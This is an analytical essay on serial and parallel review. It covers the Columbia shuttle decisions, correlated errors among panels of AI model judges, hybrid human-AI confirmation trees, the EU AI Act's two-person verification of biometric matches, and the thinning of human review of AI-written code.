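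After the accident, Ham told reporters that she had never received a formal request for images and that anyone who disagreed had been free to speak, according to Spaceflight Now. The first statement may be literally true, since Rocha's request went through another department and White's was informal. But she knew that somebody had asked for images, because she stopped the request. Her second statement conflicts with the accounts of Debris Assessment Team members, who told investigators that they expected ridicule if they raised contrary views.

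According to notes the Board obtained, Ham also said there was no point in looking because nothing could be done about any damage. This was the most important assumption behind the refusal. Suppose the strike had a 1 percent chance of having done fatal damage, pictures would have revealed it, and a rescue would then have had a one-in-four chance of success. The pictures would have saved the crew in one case out of 400, so they were worth taking if losing the crew was more than 400 times as bad as interrupting the experiments on board. The pictures were worth nothing if no rescue was possible, but nobody had examined that question before Ham refused, and the Board describes a rescue and repair plan that might have brought the crew home.

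Without pictures, the engineers fell back on a formula called Crater, which predicted damage deeper than the heat-resistant tiles were thick. They discounted this result because Crater had overstated the damage in tests. But the foam that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger than the projectiles used in those tests. The engineers told the manager they briefed that their analysis was very uncertain. When he summarized it for Ham's team an hour later, he briefly mentioned the uncertainty and said that the engineers saw no safety-of-flight issue. The official minutes of that meeting did not mention the strike.

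NASA's usual rule required proof that a shuttle was safe, but the Columbia engineers, like Thiokol's before them, had to prove that it was in danger. The table shows what happened at each stage unless someone made a convincing case for doing something else. A false approval here means treating a dangerous shuttle as safe.

| Stage | Default outcome | Error favored |
|---|---|---|
| Foam loss labeled an anomaly | The next launch waits | False rejection |
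| Foam loss labeled an action | Launches continue | False approval |
| Flight Readiness Review | No launch without every signature | False rejection on paper |
| Request for images | No images | False approval |
| Return to Earth | Columbia lands as planned | False approval |

Like the objections in the warning chain described earlier, the requests for images had to get past several people in turn. Each refusal meant that the managers' belief that Columbia was safe went untested. An organization that makes evidence of danger hard to obtain will make more false approvals, even if it requires many people to sign off.

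### Heimann's cycles of failure

*Repeated Failures in the Management of High Risk Technologies* (Heimann, 2005) describes "cycles of failure" driven by political incentives and applies the idea to both shuttle accidents. Because a disaster is visible, politicians and the public demand stricter review after one. As the disaster recedes, they become more concerned about delay and cost, and the agency comes under pressure to loosen its reviews until the next disaster.

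In the standing example, an agency under this pressure acts as if the cost ratio c rose after each disaster and then fell, although the harm from each error stays the same. With two reviewers, it would switch from serial to parallel review once its estimate of c fell below the break-even point of 10.7.

The Food and Drug Administration is a useful comparison because its delays can harm patients. Heimann's study of the agency concentrates on new AIDS therapies. A patient who might die before a drug is approved has a strong reason to complain publicly about a false rejection. When NASA postpones a safe launch, the delay mostly harms its schedule and budget. Both agencies can come under pressure to approve faster, but much of the pressure at NASA comes from the government that pays for the program and from managers who have promised to meet a date.

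NASA's records fit part of this account. In December 1988, less than three years after Challenger, debris struck Atlantis during launch, and Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. Columbia had no arm on its 2003 flight, but this does not explain why managers turned down military images. The Board describes the same pattern in an endnote, saying that organizations put safety first after a public failure and tend to backslide as the crisis fades.

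Other evidence fits the idea of a cycle less well. NASA was already lenient about foam before Challenger. After the first known loss of ramp foam, in 1983, managers closed the anomaly once workers had repaired the orbiter's tiles, and the review documents did not mention correcting the cause. The timing of the accidents is weak evidence either way, because Columbia's last flight came 88 flights after Challenger's, and a constant risk of 1 to 2 percent per flight would produce one loss every 50 to 100 flights on average, even without a cycle.

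### Culture and schedule

Chapter 8 of the Board's report compares the two accidents and puts more weight on culture and history. It applies Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance to foam, and she wrote most of the chapter, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

The comparison is a good argument against a purely structural explanation. Before Challenger's launch, 34 people discussed the O-rings in a tightly organized conference that lasted a few hours. After foam struck Columbia, engineers at several NASA centers exchanged analyses for days, often on their own initiative. Despite these very different structures, both discussions ended with managers relying on earlier reviews that had declared the problem acceptable.

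The schedule mattered too. NASA had committed to launching Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on February 19, 2004, and by December 2002 the schedule had no slack left. Ham was also due to manage launch preparations for the next shuttle flight, which NASA would have had to delay if foam proved a serious problem. Most of her questions about the strike concerned that flight. The Board calls her two roles a conflict of interest.

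O'Connor's part is harder to explain by the arrangement of reviewers, because a reviewer in an independent post may still defer to the people under review. He worked at headquarters, outside the shuttle program, and had challenged the tank project in October. But when a colleague raised the possibility of military images in January, he left the decision to the shuttle's managers.

Two accidents are too few to show how much each cause contributed, and the explanations overlap. The Board names both structure and culture as causes and, much like Heimann, blames the White House and Congress for some of the pressure. Ham's double role was a matter of structure, although it did harm because of the schedule. The disagreement matters most for choosing a remedy. If structure was the main problem, giving an outsider a veto should help a great deal, but an outsider who shares the program's beliefs may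 not use it.

### Taking waivers out of the program's hands

The Board recommended that NASA establish an independent Technical Engineering Authority. According to the report's executive summary, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, a safer organization would have a technical authority with complete control over the shuttle's requirements and any waivers to them, and a separate safety organization with authority over every level of safety oversight. Stephen Turcotte, a Board member, told Warwick that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

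This would have changed the decision of October 2002. Foam loss violated the shuttle's written requirements, so the program would have needed a waiver from people who were not responsible for its schedule. Without one, the shuttle would have stayed on the ground, and the burden of proof would have returned to those who wanted to fly. But a refusal would also have done some harm, because the next shuttle was due to bring home a space station crew who were close to their limit of 180 days in orbit.

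If Heimann is right, the authority would also come under pressure once memories of Columbia faded. The Board had a similar worry. Warwick quotes it as having "no confidence" in the shuttle's safety beyond a few years if NASA relied on renewed vigilance alone. A permanent office is harder to erode than vigilance, but NASA's earlier cuts to its safety staff show that an office can formally remain after losing the people who made it useful.

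The dispute about images arose after launch, so control over waivers would not have settled it. To prepare for emergencies in flight, the Board recommended that the Mission Management Team practice handling situations with many unknowns and working with support organizations across NASA and its contractors. It also criticized managers for failing, before both accidents, to poll participants, ask for dissenting opinions or bring in outsiders. At the January 24 meeting, Ham asked whether there were any questions, and the Debris Assessment Team's engineers said nothing, whereas a poll would have required each of them to answer.

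The wording of a poll can also affect the answers. On January 27, a manager at Johnson asked Rocha and several other engineers whether they agreed there was no safety-of-flight issue. All of them agreed, though most of Johnson's structural engineers still wanted pictures of the wing. The manager might have heard a different answer if he had asked whether they had enough evidence to call Columbia safe.

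## Tests of panels that include AI models

Two accidents are weak evidence of how often reviewers make the same mistakes. Researchers can measure this much more easily with AI models by having dozens of them judge the same items with known answers and counting how often they get the same ones wrong.

Li and Hai did this with 28 language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. Twenty were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the other eight came from eight different providers' online services. Each model had to approve or reject four kinds of item:

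- In fact checking, it judged 400 claims, each with a sentence of evidence that supported or refuted the claim.
- In mathematics, it judged 400 worked solutions, half of which contained a planted arithmetic error.
- In code review, it judged 357 short programs, including 157 that Li and Hai had altered so that they failed a test.
- In truthfulness, it judged 400 answers to questions, some correct and some popular misconceptions.

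Every model judged every item four times, for 174,384 votes. Planting faults makes the right answers certain, but a single altered symbol in a program may be easier or harder to catch than the mistakes programmers make.

### A shared part in every judgement

Li and Hai suppose that each reviewer gives an item a score made up of two random parts:

score = √ρ · W + √(1 − ρ) · ε.

All reviewers of an item share the same W, while each reviewer has a separate ε. W and ε each follow a standard normal distribution. A reviewer approves an item if the score is below a cutoff, which depends on the reviewer's p1 for good items and p2 for bad ones. The correlation between two reviewers' scores is ρ. When ρ is zero, their errors are independent, and when it is near one, they almost always give the same verdict. ρ can differ between good and bad items.

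The table applies this to three reviewers from the standing example, with ρ at 0.6 for good and bad items alike.

| Rule | False approvals, independent | False approvals, ρ = 0.6 | False rejections, independent | False rejections, ρ = 0.6 | Harm at c = 20, independent | Harm at c = 20, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 0.4 | 3.2 | 257 | 195 | 265 | 258 |
| Two must approve | 5 | 8.5 | 27 | 70 | 131 | 240 |
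| One approval is enough | 24 | 18 | 1 | 21 | 489 | 387 |

Shared errors make each extreme rule worse at preventing the kind of mistake it prevents best. The chain makes eight times as many false approvals, because a bad item with a favorable W tends to get past every reviewer. Parallel review makes about 20 times as many false rejections, because a good item with an unfavorable W tends to fail with every reviewer. Li and Hai prove that any positive correlation weakens both rules in this way.

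But each extreme rule also makes fewer errors of the other kind, so its total harm at c = 20 falls. The two-of-three committee makes more errors of both kinds and loses most of its advantage. It is now the best of the three rules only when c is between about 5 and 23, instead of between 1.3 and 48. At c = 30, a committee should therefore require two approvals if its reviewers are independent, but all three if they are correlated like these.

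A larger committee helps only up to a point. If one reviewer is right with probability p, and p is above one half, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

as the committee grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ρ at 0.6, an unlimited number of reviewers from the standing example would still accept about 14 percent of bad items, compared with 20 percent for one reviewer, and reject about 5 percent of good ones, compared with 10 percent. More votes average out the separate parts of the scores, but W remains. Li and Hai prove that no other way of combining the votes can remove the errors completely either.

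### How often the 28 models erred together

Asking the same model again added almost no new information. Li and Hai let models vary their answers at random from one run to the next, but the median correlation between a model's own votes was still 1.00, and the mean was 0.84. Between the votes of open-weight models from different families, the average correlation was 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones.

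Choosing models from different families did not clearly help. On bad items, pairs from the same family had a lower average correlation (0.48) than pairs from different families (0.60). After Li and Hai adjusted for accuracy and type of task, the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

Enlarging the committee from three models to 25 reduced the loss from errors by 11 to 21 percent in fact checking, code review and truthfulness, but increased it slightly in mathematics, where many of the smaller models did little better than chance.

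The models had to give their verdict without reasoning first. When Li and Hai let 19 of them reason step by step, correlations on bad items fell among the open-weight models on fact checking and truthfulness. Among the eight models from online services, any change was too small to measure reliably.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Li and Hai then tested whether measured error rates and correlations help in choosing an approval threshold. They estimated both from the odd-numbered items and applied the resulting thresholds to the even-numbered ones. The committees had three to nine members. To calculate the loss, they multiplied the share of bad items accepted by a weight, added the share of good items rejected, and multiplied the total by 100. The weight, which is c times the odds that an item is bad, ranged from a quarter to four.

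A simple majority produced an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold from the costs and each model's error rates, assuming independent errors, reduced the loss to 52.50. Also accounting for the correlations reduced it to 50.77. The first step therefore achieved 82 percent of the total reduction. The two calculations gave different thresholds in 41 percent of cases, but many of those differences must have had little effect on the loss.

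An organization can therefore get most of the benefit without measuring correlations, which are hard to estimate. Li and Hai had to adjust 77 percent of their committees' correlation tables because the estimates in them could not all be true at once. They also could not estimate correlations for models that approved or rejected nearly everything. Still, predictions that included correlations accounted for 97 percent of the variation in committees' losses, compared with 84 percent for predictions that assumed independence.

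The gain depends on which models are on the committee and how serious each error is. It was about 20 percent for committees of different models but only 2 percent for repeated votes from one model. A majority rule also ignores how serious each error is, so it does worse in a test where one error usually matters more than the other. The work is a preprint, and the even-numbered items came from the same four collections as the odd-numbered ones. An organization whose items differ from its test cases could choose a worse threshold.

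### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Other researchers have measured shared errors by converting a panel into an equivalent number of independent judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, that number is

n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

Here r is the correlation between errors in the reviewers' verdicts, which is lower than the correlation between their underlying scores. For reviewers in the standing example, Li and Hai's score correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an r between 0.32 and 0.37.

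In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two AI responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for online shopping. All three are preprints, like most of the studies discussed here.

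| Panel | Average correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 judge configurations, *SynthAVE* | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five open-weight models with two prompts each, Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading and five open-weight models, Hossain and colleagues | 0.19 | 3.8 |

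Kohli's panel was right on 72 percent of items in his main test, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. All nine models gave the wrong answer on 51 of the 1,000 items, and their unanimous answers were wrong 9 percent of the time. Letting them reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46, which does not fit Li and Hai's result for open-weight models. Reasoning may help only on some tasks, so an organization should not count on it to make models more independent.

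Kohli's main tests counted the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators as correct, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of annotators agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

Kohli also estimates that human panels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. This comparison probably makes people look more independent than they are, because he drew ten labels at random from the pooled answers to each item, which hides any tendency of particular annotators to make the same mistakes.

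A panel with a low equivalent number can still be useful. Hossain and colleagues warn that the number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members, but Kohli's best single model matched or beat the panel on every task. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of items, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model. To use the best model, however, an organization must first identify it using test items with known answers.

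In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. This is a poor argument for parallel review, because a rule that accepted any model's answer would also accept the wrong ones. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

### Better models share more of their mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. Shared wrong answers were more common between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies.

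Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time on one dataset, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3 percent of the time, hardly better than one model alone.

Wrong answer keys could explain part of this. Every good judge is marked wrong on items with a wrong key, and the fewer real mistakes a judge makes, the larger the share of its apparent errors that come from those items. Hossain and colleagues tested for this by flipping up to 10 percent of the labels, which barely changed the correlation among open-weight judges. But those judges were already wrong on more than a third of items, so the test is weak evidence about judges that are right more than 90 percent of the time.

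Weaker models can add independent evidence. The average correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. But the weaker models also made many mistakes of their own, so a mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5 percent of the time on the same dataset, slightly less often than the three leading models. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel was right 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for the three leading models.

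*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models were often confident in the same wrong answers. It compared them on 46 questions, too few to rule out chance in every comparison.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, which resembles parallel review because an applicant needs only one firm's approval to get an interview. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms each chose a quarter of applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants for the same job, about 20 percent got none, so applying to other firms after a rejection helped much less than it would have if the firms had chosen at random.

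The model that wrote an item can also share errors with the model that reviews it. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models that were less accurate than the judges, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. The overrating was worse when the judge and the model it judged came from the same company. An organization that uses one model to check another should therefore measure the checker's p2 on mistakes made by the model it checks.

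### Two people and an AI model

In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a person and an AI model judge each item separately. Their verdict is final if they agree, and otherwise a second person decides, so every final decision has the support of at least one person. This is the labor-saving two-of-three committee described earlier, with an AI as one member.

If each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability m, and their errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

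h² + 2h(1 − h)m.

The first term covers cases where both people would be right. The second covers cases where they would disagree and the AI agrees with the one who is right. A majority of three people has the same formula with h in place of m, so the tree does better exactly when the AI is more accurate than a person.

Suppose each person is right 70 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent. The tree is then right 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.4 percent for three people. It needs an average of 1.38 human judgements per item, while three people who stop once two agree need 2.42. The tree is also more accurate than the AI alone, but it would not be if the AI were right more than about 84 percent of the time, because the two people would then outvote the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

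Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets. The last column gives its gain in accuracy over a majority of three people.

| Task | Cases | People | AI system | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a dermoscope | 100 | 157 | Image classifier | 10.4 |
| Skin cancer, other images | 100 | 145 | Image classifier | 8.5 |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | Image classifier | 7.9 |
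| Criminal rearrest | 1,000 | 400 | Formula using age and prior crimes | 2.3 |
| Forecasts, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | Statistical forecast | 10.4 |
| Forecasts, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5 |

The tree needed between 28 and 44 percent fewer human judgements than the majority vote, and it was more accurate than a majority vote of 15 people in all six datasets. One reason is that people tend to make the same mistakes as one another. In five of the datasets, people's verdicts correlated more closely with one another's than with the AI's. The exception was criminal rearrest, where the tree's gain was smallest.

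But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in every dataset. The results support replacing one of three people with an AI, but they do not show that adding people to the AI improves accuracy. Berger and colleagues defend the human votes mainly for reasons of trust, accountability and law, and because AI systems can fail unexpectedly. Test cases like these give little information about such failures.

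The tree can do worse than a human majority if the AI is less accurate than the people. It also loses much of its advantage if the AI makes the same mistakes as the people, since the first person and the AI will then agree on a wrong answer and nobody else will look at the case.

An organization can also change the balance between the two errors by adjusting the AI's cutoff. If the AI flags every skin lesion as cancer, a patient gets the all-clear only when both people find the lesion harmless, which is serial review. If the AI flags nothing, one person's all-clear is enough, which is parallel review. Berger and colleagues reverse these labels because they treat a diagnosis of cancer as the approval. Two people without an AI can offer only these two arrangements, and cutoffs in between add a range of compromises. In every dataset, at least one cutoff reduced both kinds of error compared with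 a majority of three people.

The main accuracy figures use the cutoff that made the tree most accurate on the same cases used to measure it, though the gains remained when Berger and colleagues chose the cutoff on some cases and tested it on others. Accuracy counts missed cancers and false alarms equally. Only 20 of the 100 lesions in each skin dataset were melanoma, so clearing every lesion would be 80 percent accurate. A hospital that considers a missed cancer much worse than a false alarm should choose a different cutoff.

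Berger and colleagues assembled their trees from verdicts that people had already given on their own, so none of these people knew that they were breaking a tie. In live use, a second person who learns that a colleague and an AI disagree may tend to side with the colleague, much as the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD may have dismissed scans that only the AI had flagged. The AI's vote would then count for less than the formula assumes.

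## Human reviewers stacked over AI outputs

The European Union's AI Act will require human review of matches from remote biometric identification systems, which compare people's faces, voices or other bodily features with a database without their active involvement. Under Article 14(5), in the consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organization may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorized people have separately verified and confirmed it.

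This is serial review of the AI's output. The two people review a proposed match. A false approval means acting against the wrong person, and a false rejection means dropping a correct match. The rule covers only matches, so the reviewers cannot recover anyone the system missed.

### Who has to follow the two-person rule, and when

Recital 73 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to work for the same organization and one of them to operate the system. Under the recital, it could be enough for the system to log the separate verifications automatically. Neither passage expressly forbids the second person from looking at the first one's verdict.

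The requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disportionate. This exception covers many of the uses with the highest stakes. The European Commission's published examples of uses under the rule include identifying a burglary suspect from a security camera and a broadcaster recognizing public figures in its archive. On a literal reading, the broadcaster always needs two people, while a member state could excuse its police from the second check. Unlocking a phone with one's face falls outside the rule because the owner takes an active part.

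No organization has to comply yet. The rule was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation entered into force six days earlier and postponed it to December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the amending text on EUR-Lex, systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same.

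### What the second person removes

Suppose a system scans 200,000 faces, 25 of which belong to people on a watchlist. It flags 20 of the 25 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, or about 200 people. The system classifies 99.9 percent of the faces correctly, yet ten out of eleven alerts are false because so few of the people scanned are on the list.

People comparing strangers' faces make errors around 20 to 30 percent of the time on average, even under favorable laboratory conditions (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*). The table assumes that each reviewer confirms 80 percent of true matches and 20 percent of false ones, and that reviewers' errors are independent.

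| People who must confirm | True matches confirmed | False matches confirmed | Share of confirmed matches that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 200 | 91% |
| One | 16 | 40 | 71% |
| Two | 12.8 | 8 | 38% |
| Three | 10.2 | 1.6 | 14% |

The second person removes 32 false matches and loses 3.2 true ones. That is worthwhile unless losing a true match does more than ten times as much harm as acting against the wrong person. The cost ratio c therefore only has to exceed 0.1, whereas a second reviewer in the standing example was worthwhile only if c exceeded 10.7. The difference comes mainly from the base rate, since most of the items here are bad.

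The low base rate is therefore a good argument for the two-person rule, but two people may not be enough. More than a third of the confirmed matches are still wrong, and about 65 percent would be wrong if the reviewers' error rates were 30 percent. A search of a large database also tends to return the people who most resemble the one sought, so its false matches are probably harder to reject than pairs in a laboratory test. About 12 of the 25 people on the list escape, five because the system missed them and seven because a reviewer rejected the match.

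The rule sets a minimum number of confirmations but no limit on how many people an organization may ask. An organization could show each alert to ten people and act if any two confirmed it. This would arguably comply with the rule, but the organization would act on about 125 of the 200 false matches.

### Judging after seeing a verdict

Anyone who receives an alert already knows the system's verdict, because the system forwards only matches. Hua and colleagues tested how knowing a system's verdict affects people. Each of their 129 participants compared 78 pairs of faces, shown for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. They gave a first verdict, saw a simulated recognition system's verdict and then gave a final one. The experimenters told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

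Seeing the system's verdict made people more accurate at every speed, and it helped most when they had the least time. But on average they still did worse than the system alone. When the system was wrong, seeing its verdict made people less accurate.

The last finding rests on only six pairs of faces, because the system made two errors in each block of 26. Participants also could not look at the faces again before answering, so they had little to check the system's verdict against. An officer with the passport still in hand might resist a wrong verdict more often. In an earlier version with an easier test, Hua and colleagues found the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant.

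The way a system presents its result also affects reviewers' judgments. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments in which only 10 percent of the pairs were mismatches. People were equally accurate whether they saw the system's similarity score or only its yes-or-no verdict. But when they saw only the verdict, they were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. This bias does limited harm when nine pairs in ten match, but it would do much more in the watchlist example, where ten in eleven do not. Because the system was always right, these experiments cannot show how often people would have followed it when it was wrong.

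A colleague's verdict can have a similar influence. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) showed 195 people simulated security-camera footage. After each video, participants saw a face and decided whether it belonged to the person in the video. Before some of the faces, they read that somebody with superior face-recognition ability had found a match or no match. When the face did belong to the person in the video, a reported match made participants more accurate, more confident and faster. Participants who were better at recognizing faces were influenced too, although only one of the 195 scored high enough to count as a "super-recognizer".

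A correct verdict from a colleague improved accuracy. But the second confirmation here partly repeats the first, so an organization that requires two confirmations gets less than the two pieces of evidence it wants. Curley and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which invented verdicts attributed to another person biased people's comparisons of faces.

Voting panels are open to the same influence. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), groups of five people labeled quotations, and a label counted if at least three chose it. When the annotators could see a language model's suggestions, the overlap between the panel's labels and the model's rose by 40 percent or more. This shows that a 3-of-5 rule gives little protection against an influence that reaches all five members. The task was subjective, so the panel's labels may not have become less accurate.

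*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports only a weak tendency for people checking an AI's work on emissions tables to leave its errors unreported. People with a favorable view of AI left more errors uncorrected. The AI's accuracy on the first three tables made no clear difference to how people treated the next seven.

In the watchlist example, modest deference undoes most of the benefit of the second check. Suppose each person accepts the system's match without scrutiny on a random quarter of alerts and judges the rest as before. Together they confirm 32 false matches instead of 8, compared with 40 for one person who examines every alert. If the first person examines every alert but the second accepts the first one's decision without checking half the time, 24 false matches get through.

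Curley and colleagues cite experiments by Dowsett and Burton in which pairs working together compared faces more accurately than individuals did, partly because the weaker member adopted the stronger one's answer. But a pair that agrees on one answer has produced one verdict, and Article 14(5) calls for two separate ones. As with the nurses' double checks, a log with two names does not show whether the two people judged independently.

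### When reviewers have twice as much to review

AI can also increase human reviewers' work faster than an organization can hire more of them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before somebody merges it.

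By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who commented | 39% | 21% |
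| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer submitted about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. These counts suggest that the company was handling the extra volume with quicker approvals and automated checks. They do not prove that people stopped looking, since a reviewer can read carefully and approve without comment.

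Open-source projects show a similar lack of human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. AI-assisted changes from contributors who owned little of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, even though one would expect outsiders' changes to need more checking.

The evidence on how much effort AI-written code takes to review is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to decision.

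Requiring a second human approval for every change would nearly double the load again for a company in this position. If the extra haste raises p2 from 0.2 to 0.4 but leaves p1 at 0.9, two hurried reviewers in series make 8 false approvals and 180.5 false rejections in the standing example, compared with 10 and 95 for one careful reviewer. The second approval is then worthwhile only if c is above about 43, before counting anyone's pay. If haste pushes p2 above about 0.45, the two hurried reviewers make more errors of both kinds than the careful one.

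### What steady merge and revert rates can show

Despite the thinner human review, He and colleagues report that the company's merge and revert rates stayed stable. The merge rate is the share of all pull requests, good and bad, that the company accepted, so it can stay the same while both kinds of error change. If the reviewers in the standing example became overloaded and p2 rose from 0.2 to 0.5, while the share of bad items doubled to 10 percent, they would accept 86 percent of items instead of 86.5 percent, but false approvals would rise from 10 to 50 per 1,000.

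Calling the merge rate "stable" also understates how much it changed. It fell from 91 to 85 percent, according to a footnote, so the share of pull requests that did not merge rose by two-thirds, from 9 to 15 percent. The company may have received more bad changes, its reviewers may have rejected more good ones, or developers may have abandoned more drafts because AI had made them easy to write.

A revert undoes a change that has already merged, so the revert rate comes closer to measuring false approvals. But it misses faults that nobody has found yet and faults that a developer fixed with another change instead of a revert. The rate can also look low when the number of pull requests is growing quickly, because some of this month's reverts undo changes from earlier months, when there were fewer pull requests.

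Bug fixes might reveal some of the faults that reverts miss. At the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer had 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-written code. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature, but this comparison did not include fixes by colleagues.

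He and colleagues interpret the steady revert rate as evidence against a sudden increase in obvious faults, which is reasonable. But the rate could also have stayed flat because the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, because the lost human reviews had never caught much, or because the new faults haven't been noticed yet. The revert rate also doesn't measure false rejections, since a change that was never merged can't be reverted.

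### Arranging the people

Hiding earlier verdicts has the most direct experimental support of the ways to improve such reviews, because several of the experiments above found that a visible verdict changes people's judgements. Forensic laboratories use a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. In its basic form, an examiner records the features of the evidence before seeing any material from the suspect, then documents every later change of mind. Curley and colleagues discuss this procedure as a remedy, but their experiment tested only the influence of a verdict.

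The system's verdict is worth keeping because it made participants in the face-matching experiment more accurate. An organization can collect each verdict separately and combine them with a fixed rule, as in the hybrid confirmation tree. Hiding the system's verdict is harder with a watchlist, because every alert means the system has declared a match. The organization could mix in pairs the system had rejected, so that reviewers can't infer its verdict from receiving a pair. This would add work, and the suggestion is based only on reasoning.

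Hiding verdicts can also help measure deference. The AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this bias is hard to prove in a given case because the correct decision is often unknown. But an organization can detect deference without knowing the correct decisions, by hiding the earlier verdict on a random share of cases and checking whether people approve less often. It needs the correct decisions only to tell whether the deference does harm.

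Giving reviewers different evidence is meant to make them less likely to share the same errors. One person could compare the faces while another checks travel or work records to see whether the suspect could have been there. A strong resemblance would mislead only the first. In code review, one person could read the change while another tests the program against its specification. The support for this approach comes from the theory of correlated errors and engineers' experience with backup systems of different designs, so it is weaker evidence about people checking AI. Each reviewer sees only part of the evidence, which may make their individual verdicts worse.

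Breast-cancer screening and the tests of the hybrid tree give practical support for sending only disagreements to a third person, but whether this helps depends on the base rate. In the watchlist example, the first two reviewers would disagree on about 70 alerts. A third would confirm 5 true matches but also 13 false ones, so the organization should treat a split as a refusal unless losing a true match is more than 2.5 times as bad as acting on a false one. For code changes like those in the standing example, most splits concern good items, so a third opinion is much more useful. The third person should not know who approved, for the same reason the second should not.

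The case for setting the approval threshold by cost is mostly mathematical, and Li and Hai's test used AI models rather than people. Still, a company could use the break-even costs to save reviewers' time, for example by requiring two careful approvals for a change to its payment system and none from a person for a correction to its documentation. He and colleagues similarly recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may merge without human review and set targets for the depth of review as well as for output. Their study did not test these recommendations.

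The case for auditing random samples of both approvals and rejections is statistical, so it applies to any reviewers, human or AI. The software company could ask experienced engineers to examine random samples of silently approved changes and of changes that never merged. It could then estimate the rates of false approvals and false rejections, which it cannot do from its merge and revert rates.

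For remote identification, the AI Act requires only some of the necessary records. Under Article 12(3), reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, systems must log at least the inputs that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An auditor could recheck all 220 alerts in the watchlist example, including the 199 or so that the reviewers rejected. But the article does not require systems to log the faces they failed to match. To count the five people the system missed, the organization would have to store biometric data on thousands of passers-by, or put volunteers on a test list and see how often the system finds them.
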